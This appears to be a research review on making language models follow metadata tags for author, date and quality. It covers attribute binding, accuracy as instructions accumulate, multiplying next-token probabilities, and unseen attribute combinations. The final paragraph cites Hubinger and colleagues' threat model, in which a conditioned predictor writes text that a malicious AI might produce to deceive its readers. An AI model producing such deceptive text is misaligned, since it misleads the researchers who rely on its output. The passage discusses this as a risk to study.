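In a text predictor, the same network reads the tags and writes the document, and its training loss falls when it keeps information from the tags that helps predict the text. There is no separate encoder, trained for another task as CLIP was, that could discard the tags' structure first. This is consistent with measurements by Zarei and colleagues, in which Llama 3 mixed up attributes far less often than CLIP.

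Attention in an image model has to match each word to the right region. Tags for author, date and quality describe the whole document, so every part of the text should follow all of them, and there are no separate objects whose attributes could be swapped. The closest error would be to confuse two fields, such as by writing an essay about Darwin instead of one by Darwin, but fixed field names should make that rare. The model is more likely to miss one of the tags, for example by producing an essay with the right author and subject but the vocabulary of the wrong decade.

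The learned distribution causes much the same problem in both cases. If nearly all of an author's documents are casual posts, the model may write another casual post regardless of the quality tag. It would be drifting towards a familiar combination, as with the snowless beaches in the video experiments.

Sampling is simpler for text. A language model factorizes the probability of a document *x* exactly:

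p(x | tags) = Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, tags).

Sampling one token at a time from these probabilities gives a correct sample from the model's joint distribution, with no starting noise to search over and no approximation at intermediate steps. But an ordinary language model cannot revise what it has written. If the opening paragraph reads like a casual post, it becomes evidence about the rest of the document that competes with the tag.

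Long documents make this worse. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier test in which models had to meet requirements at set places in a very long answer. The models departed noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. It might help to repeat the tags at intervals, as Hubinger and colleagues' random placement would do.

### Keeping attributes apart in context

Language models also have to bind attributes to the right objects when a text describes several. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with contexts such as one describing a green square and a blue circle. They found that the model attaches matching vectors, called binding IDs, to its internal activations for an object and its attribute. By changing these activations, they confirmed that the model uses the vectors. The mechanism appeared in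 every sufficiently large model of the two families they examined.

With longer lists, models use more than one mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models statements such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loved pie. They transferred activations between runs with different lists to see which kind of information determined the answer. For groups at the start and end of a list of 20, the answer depended mainly on position. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the behaviour, and the models relied more on the words themselves. A combination of three mechanisms predicted the models' output with 95% agreement.

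Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can hold. They listed pairs, added distracting text and asked the model for the partner of one item. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, median capacity was 3 for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Size alone did not help much in one older family, where capacity stayed between 3 and 6 while the number of parameters grew 29-fold.

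Three tags are well within the capacity of most newer models. But recall is already unreliable at the halfway point, and repeating a tag's value is easier than writing a document that fits it.

A model can also hold information that it uses for some tasks but not others. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters in a row. A probe on the model's activations for one character's description could read the previous character's traits as well. The model used this stored copy to work out who came after whom, but not to answer direct questions about a trait.

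This matters when a sentence attaches two pairings to one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, scored near chance on questions about such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. So a language model's activations, like CLIP's text vectors, can contain a pairing that later steps fail to use, though this happens less often in the newest models.

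### How accuracy falls as instructions accumulate

Tests with many instructions come closer to the tagging proposal because they measure what the model writes. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors were omissions. With the 500-word list, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it included in a wrong form.

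Those limits are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Remembering a long list of simple demands is no longer the obstacle for the best models.

A model can include a required word in a single sentence, but a tag for date or quality applies to the whole document. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) covers a wider range of demands. The study combined up to 12 of 36 kinds of constraint, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and used a program to check each one. Across 15 models, the average pass rate for a constraint fell from about 71% when it appeared alone to 41% when there were eight. Models satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time.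 Even GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once a prompt contained seven.

The observed 5.7% rate of passing all eight constraints is probably lower than these conditions predict. It looks consistent with them because eight independent constraints at 71% would all succeed about 6% of the time (0.71⁸). But the 71% averages very different models, which raises the expected joint rate. For example, if one model passes single constraints 90% of the time and another 50%, their average is 70%, and 0.7⁸ is also about 6%. Yet the first model should pass all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never, which averages 22%.

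Vasileva found that failures within a model were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. Models fall short mainly because each constraint becomes harder to meet as others are added, as Harada and colleagues also found, and not because particular pairs clash. Success rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for constraints on words. They fell most for constraints that the model had to track throughout the text, and hardly at all for simple yes-or-no choices.

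By analogy, tags for period and quality should be among the more fragile conditions, because they also apply throughout the text. The analogy is loose, because many of the constraints involve counting, which language models do badly even in isolation. In Harada and colleagues' single-instruction tests, GPT-4o added a title 100% of the time but met a required count of a specific character only 62% of the time. Writing in the manner of 1950 is more like the ordinary prediction that models learn in training.

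### Multiplying next-token probabilities

A developer can combine separate predictions for each tag instead of giving one model all the tags. Composable diffusion does this for phrases. For text, it means multiplying the next-token probabilities, or equivalently adding their logarithms.

*DExperts* (2021) adjusts a base model with an "expert" trained on text that has the desired attribute and an "anti-expert" trained on text with an undesired one. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the three models' logits, which are the scores for each possible token before normalisation, the next token comes from

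softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where α sets the strength. *GeDi* (2020) also guides one language model with others. Its guides are models that generate text of a given class, and it trains them partly as classifiers so that they are better at telling the classes apart.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will have attribute *a*. Bayes' rule then gives

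p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

With one attribute and a perfect classifier, the method is exact. For several attributes, it adds the log probabilities from their classifiers, which assumes that the attributes are independent given the unfinished text. As with noisy images, this assumption can fail even when it holds for finished texts. For example, if most formal letters in the data are old, a formal opening is also evidence that the letter is old.

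Separate classifiers can still beat a joint model when the training data lacks the combination of conditions. Yang and Klein asked for the second line of a couplet with the right metre and rhyme and a sentence ending, but their training text contained essentially no correct couplets. Three separate classifiers succeeded for 44% of 154 opening lines, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned to receive all three conditions together. The same was true of smiling men in the experiment by Gaudi and colleagues.

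Multiplying the probabilities of two language models causes a further error. In a two-token example, both models give A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, one model gives *x* a probability of 90% and the other gives *y* 90%. After B, both models give *x* and *y* equal probability.

| Text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product | Share under the true product | Share token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
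| A x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |
| A y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |

The true product starts with A only 26% of the time, because the experts give high probability to different continuations after A. Multiplying token by token gives A a 50% chance, since each expert rates A and B as equally likely first tokens. This method leaves out the agreement between the experts' predictions for the rest of the text, which is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after A and 0.5 after B. For a real document, computing this factor would mean summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many.

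Hard rules cause the same problem. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. The texts 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. A sampler that only excludes forbidden digits as it goes produces 100 half the time, because it picks the first digit without counting how many valid texts each choice leaves.

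Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", who fits both prompts. For 200 endings, they compared the token-by-token product and the product over whole texts with the probabilities from a single prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation was 0.090 for the token-by-token product and 0.958 for the product over whole texts. The gap may be exaggerated, because they chose endings that scored well token by token, which reduced the variation in that score and could have lowered its correlation.

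Their remedy is a particle method like the ones for diffusion, but with unfinished texts instead of noisy images. It converges to the right distribution as the number of texts grows. Many methods still leave the error uncorrected. *PoEM* (2026), for example, uses the same formula as composable diffusion, with log probabilities of tokens in place of predicted noise, and describes it as an approximation.

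A single model that reads all the tags together avoids this error. Using guidance to strengthen the tags brings the error back, because guidance also combines two sets of next-token probabilities at every step.

### Attribute combinations missing from training

The closest test of the tagging proposal comes from work on controlled text generation by Zhong, Li and colleagues, *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024). They used four sets of reviews labelled for attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense, with between eight and 40 combinations in each set. They left some combinations out of training, then requested text with those combinations and used classifiers to check whether it had the requested attributes.

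One of the methods, CTRL, works much like the proposal: a single language model reads a code for each attribute and then writes the text. Distribution-Lens learns the attributes separately and combines them afterwards. The table gives the average accuracy per attribute, first for combinations in training and then for missing ones:

| Method | One combination missing | Half missing | As many missing as possible |
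|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
| FUDGE | 59.4% → 42.1% | 57.2% → 41.5% | 58.0% → 40.9% |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

In the last column, training still included every attribute value at least once. CTRL lost only 4 points when one combination was missing and 12 when training was as sparse as possible. The methods that combine separate parts lost much more, as happened with the coloured digits of Gaudi and colleagues.

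Accuracy per attribute understates the effect on whole requests. If a text needs three attributes and each succeeds independently, CTRL's drop in accuracy from 77.9% to 65.9% would lower the chance of getting all three right from 47% to 29%.

As with the drawn shapes, it matters which combinations are missing. For the middle column, Zhong and colleagues chose the missing half so that its pairs of attributes differed as much as possible from those in training, at least in the datasets with more than two kinds of attribute. When they split one dataset at random instead, CTRL's performance barely dropped.

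They suggest that a model places a new combination close to a familiar one and then leaves out the attribute that differs. A model trained on positive sports texts only in the past tense may write "The book sparked my love for sports" when asked for the present tense. To counter this, they trained models to do well on recombined attributes after each practice update. Accuracy on missing combinations rose in most cases, by up to 3.6 points, and the model's internal representations of different combinations moved further apart, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

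In other tests, the loss ranged from almost none to substantial. In *Seen to Unseen* (2023), CTRL's accuracy in dialogue fell on new combinations, from 71.3% to 67.3% for emotion and from 43.2% to 33.5% for type of utterance. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) withheld all length labels for one topic, then asked for text on that topic at a given length. A model that processed its instructions as ordinary text had little trouble, while a version of FUDGE did badly.

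Most of these methods use models that are small by current standards. A frontier model is trained on far more text and may generalise better, but nobody can easily verify that a combination is missing from its training data.

### Why tags should hold, and why rare combinations may not

There are good reasons to expect text predictors to combine tags more reliably than image models combine phrases. They have no mismatched encoder, they only need to combine three tags, and each tag applies to the whole document. Sampling from the joint model is also exact. CTRL's small loss with one combination missing is direct evidence, although it comes from an older model and simpler attributes.

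Web-scale data also pairs many tag values with a wide range of others, and this kind of variety helped models generalise in the experiments with drawn shapes. A quality score, for example, appears with thousands of authors and every recent year. By analogy, the model should learn what the score means separately from who wrote the document, and be able to apply it to an author whose documents never received it.

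The same analogy suggests that a model will combine author and date tags poorly. An author's documents cover a few decades at most, so a model could learn the author's style and period as one thing. A request for an essay by Darwin dated 1990 might produce Victorian prose or a modern essay about Darwin.

A future date is harder still, because it lies outside the training range. In the shape experiments, an unfamiliar position also damaged size and shape. It is unknown whether an unfamiliar date would damage the author's style or the quality of a text. Dates do have an advantage over positions on a grid, since the model's training data contains a lot of text about how years follow one another. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training on documents in order of date, so that each new document is later than all those the model has already been trained on.

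Tags have another weakness that better learning cannot remove. A tag is an observation about a document, and it can be wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 of an author's documents is excellent, and the quality tag is wrong 1% of the time. Among this author's documents tagged "excellent", the share that really are excellent is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

A perfect predictor would therefore write an ordinary document 91% of the time. To the user, the model seems to have left something out, but it has learned its data correctly. The rarer the combination, the more likely the tag is a mistake.

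Hubinger and colleagues recommend making the training tags as accurate as possible and adding more observations that support the request. If a second quality tag is also wrong 1% of the time, with errors independent of the first tag's, the share of excellent documents rises from 9% to 91%. Two scores from the same classifier would not produce this increase, because they would tend to be wrong about the same documents.

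Some rare combinations may be dangerous even when the output satisfies every tag. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a full solution to the alignment problem is very unlikely to appear today. If the tags call for one, a model may assign a higher probability to a malicious AI having written the document to deceive its readers than to a human researcher having suddenly succeeded. The output could then match the requested date, source and apparent quality but be the text a malicious AI would write.
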